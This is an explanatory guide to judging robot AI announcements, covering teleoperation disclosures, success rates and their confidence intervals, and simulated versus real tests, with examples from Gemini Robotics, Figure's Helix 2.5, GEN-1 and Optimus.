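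A model can also be available to download before it is ready for work. A month after Physical Intelligence released π0, the venture investor James Falkoff still classed it as a research model. In *When will we get the ChatGPT of robotics?* (2025), he argued that work on such models had emphasized novelty over reliability, and that they needed more breakthroughs before companies could use them in production.

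Google DeepMind's series began in the same month. Parada, in *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world*, introduced the first Gemini Robotics as a robot model based on Gemini 2.0. The newsletter article *gemini robotics er 2 explained* dates it to March 12, 2025, and lists it as open to trusted testers only. The September 2025 model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, ran three different robots with one set of weights: a two-armed tabletop machine, a pair of Franka research arms and the Apollo humanoid. The paper *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes tests in which one robot performed tasks that only another robot's training data had covered. (Most of its scores give credit for partial progress, so they aren't success rates.)

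In July 2026, Gemini Robotics 2 became the first model in its series to control the entire body of the humanoid robot Apollo. Earlier models had moved only its upper body. In one demonstration, Apollo walked to a table, picked up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. Figure had announced whole-body control with Helix 02 earlier that year, so this was a first only for Google DeepMind.

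Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists the company's own test results. Apollo picked up objects from a shelf in 76% of attempts, from a table in 68% and from the floor in 46%. So the claim that Gemini Robotics 2 "controls an entire humanoid" was true in July 2026, but the robot still failed more than half the time when picking objects up from the floor.

### Backdating from a stronger system

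It is a common mistake to date a system's newest abilities from the release of its first version. Gemini Robotics 2 runs a whole humanoid, but the first Gemini Robotics model, from March 2025, could not. According to a footnote in *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the versions of the first model that ran on the Apollo humanoid and the Franka arms were specialists, trained further for particular tasks, with "little generalization beyond variations of the trained tasks". General ability came six months after the first model, and control of the legs came 16 months after it.

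The same mistake is possible with GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, even though they don't share a robot product. An OpenAI model controlled a robot arm in both 2023 and 2026. But GPT-4 received coordinates from another program and planned a motion that the arm followed without feedback, whereas Astra works from new images after each movement and can correct itself. Treating these as one ability that has existed since 2023 makes progress look slow and steady, and hides how much of the improvement in direct control came in a few months of 2026.

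To avoid backdating, one can write down the exact ability first and then look for the earliest version with published evidence of it. The product's name doesn't help establish the date, and a later paper's description of earlier systems helps only if it reports what they did in tests.

### Counting a press release as the event

A press release gives a precise date for an announcement, but the events it describes may have happened earlier. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's next robot model on November 10, 2026. By then, Apollo robots had used the model on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where they took metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order the cars required. *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (Infobae, 2026) reported a success rate of 96%.

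The announcement came on November 10, after the factory trial. The model has not been generally released. Infobae reports that it is available only to Google's robotics partners, with no date for wider access. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the work lasted or how fast the line ran. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the trial met a definition that requires sustained work. Apptronik, which makes Apollo, credited much of the improvement to a few weeks of additional training, so the trial probably wouldn't meet a definition that rules out preparation for the task.

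Announcements also tend to list abilities without giving their success rates. The one for Gemini Robotics 2 mentions sealing a ziplock bag, which the robot managed in 40% of attempts in the tests that Innovation Post lists. It unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. The announcement may be enough to date bag sealing if the definition requires a single success, but if the robot must usually succeed, that milestone hasn't been reached yet.

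If a press release's claims are true, the event took place no later than the day of publication, so the release still gives a latest possible date. It doesn't establish the exact date, or show that the event met conditions the company never mentioned. Partnership announcements are even less informative. The one Figure and OpenAI made in February 2024 dates only their agreement to work together, not anything a robot had done.

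### Dates under six definitions

The table uses the earliest adequate public evidence from the systems above. A "by" date means that less well-known work may have come earlier. The July 2026 entry refers to the simulated tests by Berman and colleagues. The August entry refers to a trial by the independent evaluator Robocurve, in which Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to put a block in a bowl.

| Definition | Date | Kind of date | Evidence |
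|---|---|---|---|
| A general language model chooses the steps and trained skills carry them out | by April 2022 | paper | SayCan completed 74% of 101 instructions in a mock kitchen and 60% in a real one, according to Ahn and colleagues |
| A vision-language model, trained further on robot data, outputs the movements | by July 2023 | paper | RT-2, in about 6,000 trials by Brohan and colleagues |
| An untuned general model plans a whole motion, which the robot follows without looking again | by October 2023 | first posting of a paper | GPT-4 on 30 tasks with a real arm, in the study by Kwon and colleagues |
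| One set of weights runs both two-armed machines and a humanoid's upper body | by September 2025 | announcement, with a paper in October | Gemini Robotics 1.5 on three robots |
| An untuned general model controls an arm directly, using new camera images after each movement | by July 2026 in simulation, by August 2026 on a real robot | developer's study, then an outside test | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6% of simulated attempts; Understanding Robots reports the Opus 5 trial |
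| A robot does most ordinary chores in homes it has never seen | not yet | none | π0.5 did some chores in new homes in 2025, but Wang, who proposed the 80/80 test, still placed that milestone in the future in August 2026 |

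## Checking an announcement of a new robot system

Most people first hear of a new robot system through a video and a blog post from the company that built it. Eight questions are usually enough to work out how much the announcement proves. The questions that save the most time come first, because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary. For example, if a person was steering the robot, a reader trying to date autonomy doesn't need to know how many attempts it made.

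### Eight questions to ask

The first thing to check is whether a person was controlling the robot. The company should state that the robot worked autonomously in the attempt on film, preferably in a label on the clip, because viewers can rarely tell by watching. Words such as "assisted" or "supervised" suggest that somebody could take over. A humanoid may also walk by itself while a person moves its hands or speaks through it. A robot trained through teleoperation can still perform autonomously. Tesla's workers, for example, have worn motion-capture suits and VR headsets to train its robots, according to Fortune (2025).

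Even if a robot runs autonomously, the company may have trained it in the room where it was filmed. Companies use "zero-shot" for a new place, a new object or a new task, so it helps to ask about each one separately. In a good announcement, the company specifies where the training data came from and whether anyone retrained the model on site, rather than only showing footage of a single tidy kitchen. Figure's Helix 02 could unload a dishwasher, but Fox points out that Figure had trained it on data from the places where it would operate.

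The next step is to find out which model made the movements, since a company may name a famous model that only did the planning. The announcement may show this by describing what each program put out, such as instructions, movement targets or motor commands. If it only has a phrase like "powered by GPT-6", readers can credit the feat to the whole system but not to the model.

A success rate means little without the number of attempts and a rule for what counts as one. Sunday Robotics, which is developing a home robot, reported that its ACT-2 model folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. Figure's newest robot passed its towel test 62% of the time, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), but each attempt required four folded towels in a basket. If mistakes on each towel were independent, that would be about 89% per towel, which is still below Sunday's rate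 but much closer to it. If a company doesn't give the number of attempts, the safe assumption is that it filmed many and chose the best.

A "1x" label on a robot video means it plays at true speed. If there is no label, viewers can judge the speed from something the robot doesn't control, such as pouring water or a person in the background. A cut may hide a failed grasp, a long pause or somebody putting the objects back.

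A live demonstration can't be edited, and the company can't discard a bad attempt afterwards. But a remote operator could still be controlling the robot, and one live success is almost no evidence of the success rate. This is why the question of whether a demonstration was live comes so late in the list.

Who measured the robot also matters. Developers who test their own robots carefully fix the pass rules beforehand, use graders who don't know which model is running, and count the failures. Testing by an outsider is better still, partly because outsiders choose different things to measure. The research organization Epoch AI assesses robots on reliability, speed relative to a human, cost and operating constraints, and transfer to new places and objects. Company announcements often cover reliability but leave out cost.

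The last thing to check is whether outsiders can try the system, which they can if the company sells it, offers it over the internet or publishes the model's weights. Having "early access partners" is a weaker sign, because the company picks them and they may not be free to publish what they find.

### Optimus and NEO

In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids danced and served drinks to guests at We, Robot, a company event near Los Angeles. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said Optimus would be able to babysit, walk the dog and mow the lawn, according to Deseret News (2024). Days later, Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024) reported that employees elsewhere had overseen many of the robots' conversations and other interactions with guests. Its unnamed sources said the robots could use AI to walk without outside control.

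The event therefore supports only a claim about walking, and that claim depends on anonymous sources. It is not evidence that Optimus could tend a bar by itself. Tesla didn't advertise the human help or publish a list of which actions people had controlled, but guests could find out about the help by asking. One was told, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous."

Tesla may have used operators because Musk's request for the robots came late in the planning, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by Fortune. If so, the robots might have been able to do more by themselves in a laboratory than they did at the party. Tesla responded with a video of the robot's capabilities, according to Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024). A year later, Musk described the movements in a martial arts clip as "AI, not tele-operated". The video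 and the clip demonstrate other abilities, so they don't show how well Optimus serves drinks without help.

The robot maker 1X has been more open about its operators. Its home humanoid, NEO, costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that 1X tells buyers NEO will arrive with basic autonomy and that they can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports heavier dependence on operators, who had to take over using a VR headset for almost anything slightly complex, such as fetching water from the fridge, loading the dishwasher or folding a sweater.

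1X uses recordings of these sessions, along with video of daily life in homes, to train a model that should need less help over time. This is a sensible way to get data from real homes, and customers may not mind a person controlling the robot remotely, though they may object to a stranger seeing into the house. But since a person could be controlling NEO, footage of it doing a chore is evidence of autonomy only if 1X says that nobody was connected.

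The evidence supports the claim that 1X has offered for sale a home robot, NEO, that does simple things alone and harder things with an operator's help. The most useful missing number is the share of chores that NEO finishes without an operator. 1X planned to begin US deliveries in 2026, and owners could then measure that share themselves.

### GEN-1

In April 2026, the start-up Generalist announced GEN-1, a model that controls robots, and reported an average success rate of 99% "on tasks where previous models achieve 64%". It labeled clips "1x speed, fully autonomous" and also posted recordings of long runs, sped up 50 times and labeled as such.

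The 99% average covers three tasks: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. The company's previous model, GEN-0, scored 50%, 81% and 62% on them, an average of 64%. For three other tasks, Generalist reported only how long the robot kept going: 86 T-shirts in a row, 1,800 blocks in a row, and more than an hour of sorting car parts into kits. It published no trial counts with the 99% figures.

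Long runs are impressive but hard to turn into a success rate. A robot that folds 99% of boxes correctly has only a 13% chance of folding its next 200 correctly. But if it keeps folding, it will produce a perfect run of 200 after an average of about 650 boxes, and the company can post that run. Generalist also describes its runs as "without intervention", which could mean only that nobody had to step in, even if the robot folded some shirts badly and moved on.

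Before its "one hour of robot data", GEN-1 had trained on half a million hours of recordings from people wearing sensors as they worked. The hour is still meaningful because none of the earlier data came from robots, so GEN-1 had to learn both the task and the robot's body in that time. But the hour also means that GEN-1 had practiced every task in the announcement, so the results are evidence of reliability after brief training, not of an ability to do unfamiliar jobs.

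Generalist also made clear what it timed. GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds from the first touch to the last fold, compared with about 34 seconds for earlier models. The time excludes fetching the next box, so a factory couldn't use it to work out boxes per hour.

If Generalist's count can be trusted, the announcement supports the fairly strong claim that, after about an hour of robot data per task, one system did three fiddly, repetitive jobs with about 99% success. Generalist says that other tasks it tried did not reach this level, but doesn't say how many. It gave only selected partners access to GEN-1. The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* asked whether GEN-1 was the new state of the art, but took its figures from Generalist's post. Generalist has since announced a successor, GEN-1.5, but this gives outsiders no evidence of how often GEN-1 fails.

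### GENE-26.5

A month after GEN-1, Genesis AI (2026) announced "the first robotic brain to give robots human-level physical manipulation capabilities". Its evidence was a video of a two-armed robot cracking an egg with one hand, chopping tomatoes, pipetting liquid in a laboratory, bundling wires, solving a Rubik's cube and playing the piano. In the press release, the company credits all this to its model, GENE-26.5, and claims that the video has "proven" what the model can do.

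Genesis AI's engineers were more careful in *GENE-26.5* (2026), a technical account dated the next day, where they wrote of advancing "to near-human level". They also disclosed that the piano playing came from a separate policy, which they had trained in simulation to test the control system "and for fun". GENE-26.5 turned the cube, but an external solver chose the moves and passed them to the model as instructions in words. And although the press release presents the model together with the company's new robotic hand, the robot was using different hardware, and the new hand was the next step.

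The other clips are still remarkable. Genesis AI says that a single model performed all of them autonomously and at true speed, including a four-minute cooking sequence with more than 20 steps, and that most of the difficult skills needed less than an hour of robot data. If this is accurate, one model could do each of these tasks at least once by May 2026.

"Human-level" is a much bigger claim and would need a comparison with humans. A cook can crack egg after egg without getting shell in the bowl, and the video can't show whether the robot could do the same. Genesis AI's descriptions of the filmed tasks give no success rates or numbers of attempts, yet its chief executive, Zhou Xian, said the robots could do such work "reliably, at scale".

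Genesis AI explains reasonably why it measured mostly in simulation. Each real trial occupies a robot and a human evaluator for minutes, and the company estimates that repeating one of its simulated experiments in the real world would have taken 2,700 hours. It promised to publish evidence that its simulator predicts real performance. But the robot had already made the real attempts for the video, so counting them would have taken no extra robot time.

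### Helix 2.5

Figure's announcement of Helix 2.5 is the most thoroughly documented of the group. Brett Adcock, the company's founder, posted it on September 17, 2026. Fox's article came out on October 8, so using its date would place the announcement three weeks late. According to Adcock (2026), Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoid work in them "without any new training".

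Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the rules Figure set before the trials. The robot got no partial credit, and an attempt counted as a failure if anyone stepped in for safety reasons. 极客公园 gives the results for each chore.

| Chore | What the robot had to do | Time limit | Successes in 140 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a living room | put all 13–15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 (40%) |
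| Fold towels | fold four towels, with corners within an inch of each other, and put them in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 (62%) |
| Make a bed | bring the pillows and both top corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed, with the fabric smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 (67%) |

In total, the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. The homes, toys, towels and bedding were all new to it, but Figure had already trained a separate version of the model for each of the three chores, using data from elsewhere. Figure used the same three versions in every home. Nobody has shown that the robot could do a fourth chore, or choose among the three when a householder asked.

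For comparison, Figure also trained a second set of policies in the same way, but without the first stage of training on Index, its large collection of recordings of people going about their lives. Those policies succeeded 9% of the time. The evaluations were blind and the Index training was the only difference, so that training very probably caused most of the improvement.

Two of Figure's rivals criticized the results. Tony Zhao, a co-founder of Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work requires generalization and reliability, and pointed out that the robot failed almost half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid systems, argued that the results show the opposite of what Figure claims because, in his view, a system generalizes only if it works in a new place every time.

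Zhao is right that few people would want a robot this unreliable around their children or glassware. Ensslen's argument is weaker, because a robot can fail often for reasons other than being in an unfamiliar home. Comparing its results in familiar and unfamiliar places would show how much the setting matters. Figure says that Helix 2.5 in new homes matched the success rate of an earlier Helix 02 policy on the same chore in the place where that policy had trained. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the chore. But the two models differ in other ways, so running Helix 2.5 itself in a home where it had trained would be a better test.

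Other parts of the announcement are less informative than they sound. Figure emphasized that the robot succeeded at least once in every home. With an average of 14 attempts per home, a robot that succeeded only 20% of the time would do that in about 96% of homes. Adcock also posted four hours of footage, far more than most companies release, but it can't show every trial at true speed because that would leave an average of 34 seconds for each.

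Figure also reported a "scaling law" in which the model's error in predicting the robot's next action fell by a predictable amount each time Figure doubled the Index data. The law describes prediction error rather than how often the robot finishes chores. Figure has published success rates only with and without Index, so readers can't work out how much more data it would take to raise the success rate from 56% to 90%.

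The evidence supports the claim that Figure's specialized robot model completed three practiced chores in 56% of attempts, in 30 homes from which it had no data. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 had already worked in unfamiliar homes in 2025, so the advance is using a humanoid's whole body and publishing the failures. The homes may also have been easy. 极客公园's reporter thought they looked like 30 well-lit show homes, and 爱范儿 wondered about Lego in the carpet and charging cables in the sofa. Later coverage repeats the company's numbers but adds no new trials. Gulf News reports in *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* that the system is not on sale. Figure cautions that it hasn't solved general humanoid robotics.

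### Unitree's painters and chess players

On November 5, 2026, Wang Xingxing told an audience in Shanghai that Unitree's humanoids could paint pictures and play chess without training for either. He said the robots used the latest AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-6, and could change the water for their brushes and mix pigments. Unitree showed video of the robots painting but gave no live demonstration, according to Dir.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи на Unitree вече рисуват и играят шах без предварително обучение*.

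This is the thinnest evidence, although it bears most directly on whether general-purpose AI now runs robots. If GPT-6 chose the movement targets for a humanoid's arms and hands, it controlled the robot directly, and a humanoid is much harder to control than a bench-mounted arm. If it chose the next color and a trained policy handled the movements, it was only a planner, as in SayCan. Wang's description fits both. In a speech that day he also said that two Unitree robots had fought each other autonomously, but Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026) attributes the fighting to an end-to-end world model, so his two claims involve different kinds of AI.

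The claim is plausible, because GPT-6 Astra had painted with a cheap robot arm in September and outsiders have since tested it on other robots. Astra is also so slow at controlling a robot directly that a live demonstration would be dull, which is a harmless reason to prefer video.

Wang said that the main obstacle was now the "last millimeter", the mismatch between the model's inputs and outputs and what the robot physically does. In August he had described a robot that almost has hold of an object but can't correct the final small error, so its success rate collapses, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years* (2026). Feng reports in *Unitree's Wang Xingxing sees tipping point for embodied robots' mass commercial adoption* that Wang said in October that people still had to check the robots' motion and task performance.

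The number of failed attempts matters a great deal, and Dir.bg's account of the talk doesn't include it. For now, we can say that Unitree has video of humanoids painting, and that Wang attributes this to general-purpose models without special training. Chess would be the better test because a piece has to end up standing on the right square, whereas a brushstroke that lands a few millimeters off still looks like painting. An uncut recording of one whole game, with a clock in view and a log of GPT-6's outputs, would answer most of the open questions.

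### A checklist for the next announcement

1. Write the claim in one sentence, with the robot, the task, the place and the date.
2. Cross out anything a person controlled. If the company doesn't say, write "autonomy not stated".
3. Add what the robot had practiced: this task, these objects, this place, or none of them.
4. Name the program that chose the movements. If the company doesn't identify it, credit the system as a whole.
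5. Look for a success rate. If there is none, the announcement is a demonstration. Note whether the footage is live, uncut and at true speed, and skip to step 8.
6. If there is a rate, it is a measured result. Record the number of attempts and the rule for passing. If either is missing, mark the result provisional.
7. If someone with no stake in the company ran the trials and published them, failures included, it is an independent result.
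8. Check whether customers have the system and can use it without the developer's staff. If so, it is also a product. This is a separate question, because a product may have no published success rate, and a well-tested system may never go on sale.

| Category | What one can safely write | Announcements that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | "The robot has done this at least once", plus any human help | Optimus in 2024 (with remote operators), GENE-26.5, Unitree's painting |
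| Measured result | "It succeeded in this many attempts out of this many, according to the developer" | Helix 2.5; GEN-1, provisionally, for lack of trial counts |
| Independent result | "Outsiders found that it succeeded this often" | none of the six |
| Product | "Customers can use it", plus what it still needs people for | NEO, once it is in customers' homes, with remote help for harder chores |

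## Working out how much a success rate proves

In one experiment, the independent evaluator Robocurve counted 19 successes in 20 tries, or 95%. That figure describes only those 20 tries. Somebody deciding whether to trust the robot wants to know its true rate, which is the share of attempts it would complete if it repeated the task indefinitely under the same conditions. A short trial can only narrow down the true rate, not give its exact value.

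### The range behind a percentage

A confidence interval is the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. A robot with a true rate of 75% would succeed in at least 19 of 20 tries only about 2.4% of the time, so Robocurve's robot is probably at least that good. A robot with a true rate of 99.9% would fail at least once in 20 tries only about 2% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson method excludes every true rate that would give less than a 2.5% chance of a result at least this good, or less than a 2.5% chance of one at least this bad. For 19 successes in 20 tries, the interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. It is called a 95% interval because intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

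Even a perfect score leaves a wide range of possible true success rates. A robot that fails three times in ten still has a 2.8% chance of ten straight successes, so 10 out of 10 is compatible with any true rate above about 69%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses another common formula, the Wilson interval, which puts the limit at 72%, but the choice of formula matters much less than the number of attempts.

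NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* shows how slowly the interval around a success rate narrows as attempts are added. If a robot succeeds in 90% of 70 attempts, the interval is more than 15 percentage points wide. Narrowing it to about two points either way takes 1,030 attempts. As a rule, halving the width takes four times as many attempts.

| Result | Success rate | 95% interval |
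|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69–100% |
| 19 of 20 (Robocurve) | 95% | 75–99.9% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83–100% |
| 63 of 70 | 90% | 80.5–95.9% |
| 927 of 1,030 | 90% | 88.0–91.8% |
| 237 of 420 (Figure's Helix 2.5) | 56% | 52–61% |
| 778 of 785 (Sunday's ACT-2) | 99.1% | 98.2–99.6% |

These intervals assume that the attempts are independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that robot trials may not be, since they often share a setup or an operator. One badly aimed camera can spoil a whole day's attempts. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that for a claim about unseen objects, the relevant sample size is the number of objects the robot tried, not the number of attempts.

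The same reasoning applies to Figure's claim about unfamiliar homes, which rests on 420 attempts in 30 homes. If the home alone decided whether each attempt succeeded, the 420 attempts would provide only as much evidence as 30 independent attempts, and the interval would widen to about 37–75%. The homes can't have mattered that much, because the robot succeeded at least once in all of them, but the true uncertainty is probably greater than the table shows.

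### From one step to a working day

Most useful jobs have many steps. If a robot completes each step 99% of the time and any failure ruins the job, it will finish a 50-step job about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 95% per step, it will finish a 20-step job about 36% of the time. To finish a 50-step job 90% of the time, it must complete each step about 99.8% of the time.

The ability to recover from mistakes changes these figures a great deal. If the robot notices every failed step and can retry it once, with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, and it finishes the 20-step job 95% of the time. But this works only for mistakes it can undo, such as dropping a sponge rather than a wine glass.

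A task's difficulty depends on the kind of steps it involves as well as their number. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) tested robot policies on 120 simulated tabletop tasks in *RoboLab*. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded about 20% of the time at seven-step tasks, but never at slightly shorter or longer ones. The seven-step successes came mostly from one task, putting cubes and blocks in a bin, in which no step depended on an earlier one.

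Counting failures is more useful for a machine that repeats one job all day. A robot that makes one attempt a minute makes 480 in an eight-hour day.

| Success rate | Chance of 20 successes in a row | Chance of 50 in a row | Failures at 480 attempts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.5% | 48 a day |
| 95% | 36% | 8% | 24 a day |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | about 5 a day |
| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | about one every 2 days |
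| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.5% | about one every 21 days |

At this pace, the 96% success rate reported for Google DeepMind's model at Mercedes-Benz would mean about 19 failures a day. A perfect 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of 83%, so a robot with that score could still fail 80 times a day.

There is a shortcut for runs without a failure, known as the rule of three: after *n* attempts with no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. It comes from asking which failure rate *f* would give a 5% chance of a perfect run, or (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *f*, the answer is very close to 3/*n*. (The rule is slightly more generous than the table of intervals because it puts the whole 5% on one side.)

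Generalist's robot folded 86 T-shirts in a row, which by this rule would put its failure rate below 3.5%. But the limit doesn't apply if Generalist picked its best run out of many. Showing that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or more than six working days at one attempt a minute.

### Comparing two systems fairly

Companies often claim that a new model beats an old one. Luck affects both scores, so this takes more attempts than people tend to expect. To tell a 60% system from a 70% one, *Physical AI* calculates that a tester needs about 356 attempts with each. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Yet robot studies typically make 10 to 60 attempts per setting, according to Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*

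Extra attempts don't help if the test favors one system. Both systems need to be tested on the same scenes, since moving a cup a few centimeters can decide whether an attempt succeeds. The tester should randomize the order in which the systems run, or one may get all the attempts in good light. The tester also shouldn't know which system is running, because they have to decide when to give up on a stuck robot and whether a towel counts as folded.

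The last requirement is a stopping rule fixed in advance. If two systems are equally good and a tester checks the scores at five points, stopping as soon as a lead looks statistically significant, the risk of declaring a false winner rises from 5% to about 14%. Adding attempts after an inconclusive result causes the same problem. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues developed a method that lets testers check after every attempt but requires stronger evidence to compensate for the repeated checks. The tester sets the error risk and the maximum number of attempts beforehand. The method needed up to 32% fewer attempts than earlier methods of this kind.

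The Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025) met all of these requirements in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. A large behavior model is a robot policy trained on many tasks, in this case with about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. The team tested whether such a model, after further training on one job, does that job better than a policy trained only on that job.

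Each robot was a pair of arms at a table. For each starting scene, a tester ran every policy in random order without knowing which one was running. Between runs, the tester rebuilt the scene by lining up the live camera view with a picture of the original layout. The team made 50 real attempts, and usually 200 simulated ones, for each combination of task, policy and conditions. In total, it made 1,800 real attempts and more than 47,000 simulated ones. Other staff rechecked about a quarter of the score sheets and found a 2.3% discrepancy in the success results.

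The broadly trained policies did better when all the tasks were pooled, but the results for single tasks were less clear. The team tested five long real-world jobs, such as coring and slicing an apple. The broadly trained policy had a significantly higher success rate on two of them, but 50 attempts were too few to tell the policies apart on the other three. If 50 careful attempts are often too few, many published comparisons based on 10 or 20 prove very little. The team warned that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

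The study's intervals don't cover chance variation in training, and retraining the same policy on the same data might produce a better or worse one. The team also aimed for tasks hard enough that policies would succeed about half the time, because differences are easiest to see there, so the study's success rates are a poor guide to how such robots would do at easier work.

Testers in different places can use different scenes, as long as both systems in each comparison are tested in the same one. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), testers at seven universities chose their own tasks and ran two policies one after the other, without being told which policies they were. The 612 comparisons produced a ranking of seven policies that was closer to the result of exhaustive testing than a ranking from a conventional fixed set of 17 tasks.

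Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, extended this approach to several kinds of robot, with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites. When they trained five policies on the same demonstrations, the rankings on different robots agreed only weakly, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The best policy for one arm may therefore be a poor choice for another. A top-ranked policy can also be unreliable. Without training for the specific task, the policy that ranked first in all six task categories succeeded in only 6% to 13% of its attempts across the categories.

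### Partial credit and full success

Under a pass-or-fail rule, a robot that drops a plate just short of the rack scores the same as one that never moved. Partial credit separates them by giving points for milestones, such as grasping the plate and lifting it. Nguyen and colleagues tested policies on Unitree's G1 humanoid. None completed any of the five tasks, so every policy had a success rate of zero, but their average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

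The extra detail also makes comparisons quicker. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) develops a test that works like a series of bets. A tester starts with $1 and, before each pair of attempts, stakes some of the money on the new system. The money grows if the new system scores higher and shrinks if it scores lower, in proportion to the gap. If the new system is no better, the tester can't expect to make a profit and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. A tester who reaches $20 can therefore stop and declare the new system better.

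When applied to the Toyota data, this test used partial credit to separate two policies on a simulated fruit-sorting task after 18 attempts each, whereas the best pass-or-fail method needed 77. On the real robots, it needed about a quarter fewer attempts across five tasks.

But people can easily mistake a progress score for a success rate. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, a policy nearly closed a laptop in 24 of 25 attempts but fully closed it in only seven. Its progress score was 80% and its success rate was 28%. On RoboLab's complex tasks, π0.5 earned 44% of the available points but completed the task in only 13.5% of its attempts. A progress score also depends on how the tester divides up the task, since adding easy milestones raises it.

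Partial credit is therefore best for comparing systems and seeing where they fail, but a claim that a robot can do a job needs full success. Even a fully successful attempt can include mistakes. NVIDIA describes a robot that put all the plastic bottles in a bin, as instructed, and then added an orange. The attempt counted as a success because the instruction covered only the bottles.

### Simulated and real attempts

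Simulation makes large samples practical, and testers can repeat a scene exactly. But a simulator may get friction, contact or the look of a scene wrong. Simulated success rates can be too low as well as too high. The Toyota team found two tasks on which policies did better in reality than in simulation, in one case probably because the simulator's time limit cut off attempts that would eventually have succeeded.

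RoboLab provides some of the best-known evidence that simulated results carry over to real robots. Yang and colleagues tested policies trained on real robot data, so the policies couldn't have memorized the simulator. Four of them also had real-world ratings from RoboArena, and they came in the same order on both tests, which is a rank correlation of 1.00, the highest possible.

With only four policies, however, there are 24 possible orders, so an unrelated test would have about a 4% chance of producing the same order by luck. The four were also closely related. Three were versions of Physical Intelligence's π models, and the fourth used PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0 was built. Their simulated success rates ranged from 3.4% to 28%, and systems that far apart are easier to rank than systems with similar rates.

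The agreement also covers only how policies rank. RoboArena's ratings are relative, so they can't show whether a policy that succeeds 28% of the time in RoboLab would succeed as often on a real table. Yang and colleagues didn't check whether the two tests agree on individual tasks. RoboLab mainly covers rigid objects on tabletops, so it does little to predict whether a robot can fold laundry.

These gaps matter more as new systems join the ranking. NVIDIA states on its leaderboard that policies rank in RoboLab "as they do in the real world". By early December 2026, 13 systems ranked above π0.5, the best of the original four, but none of the 13 had been part of that comparison. The leader, AMP1, is built around a language model and had succeeded in 2,579 of 3,000 attempts, or 86%. The interval is narrow, at about 85–87%, but it accounts only for luck within the simulator, not for differences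 between the simulator and the real world.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines whether a few real attempts and many simulated ones can together give a valid interval for real performance. In principle, a tester can use the real attempts to correct the simulated success rate. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes. The tester recreates 50 of those scenes in reality, and the robot's success rate is ten percentage points lower than in the simulated versions of the same 50. The corrected estimate is 70%, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of real attempts. The simulated runs help only if the robot tends to succeed and fail in the same scenes in simulation as in reality.

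## What tests of general-purpose models on robots found in 2026

Before the autumn of 2026, general-purpose models did badly in robot tests, even when other software handled the movements. In Butter-Bench, a 2025 test by the start-up Andon Labs, language models directed a robot vacuum through the steps of delivering butter in an office. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%.

### Direct control in July 2026

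Models did far worse when they also had to choose the movements. Berman and colleagues tested direct control on LIBERO, a benchmark of 40 simulated kitchen tasks for one robot arm. Claude Mythos Preview had the highest success rate, at 5.5%, and many of the other models never completed a task. They could nearly always do part of a task, such as moving the gripper to the right object, but they seldom gripped the object well.

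The control interface mattered about as much as the model. Besides testing aids such as the cursor, the team paired each model with MolmoAct, a specialized vision-language-action model. MolmoAct proposed every movement, and the general model could accept, adjust or replace it. Success rates were far higher than under direct control, but every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview in particular often overrode proposals that would have worked. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never do alone, Mythos Preview completed a substantial share, so the general model was useful mainly where the specialized one failed.

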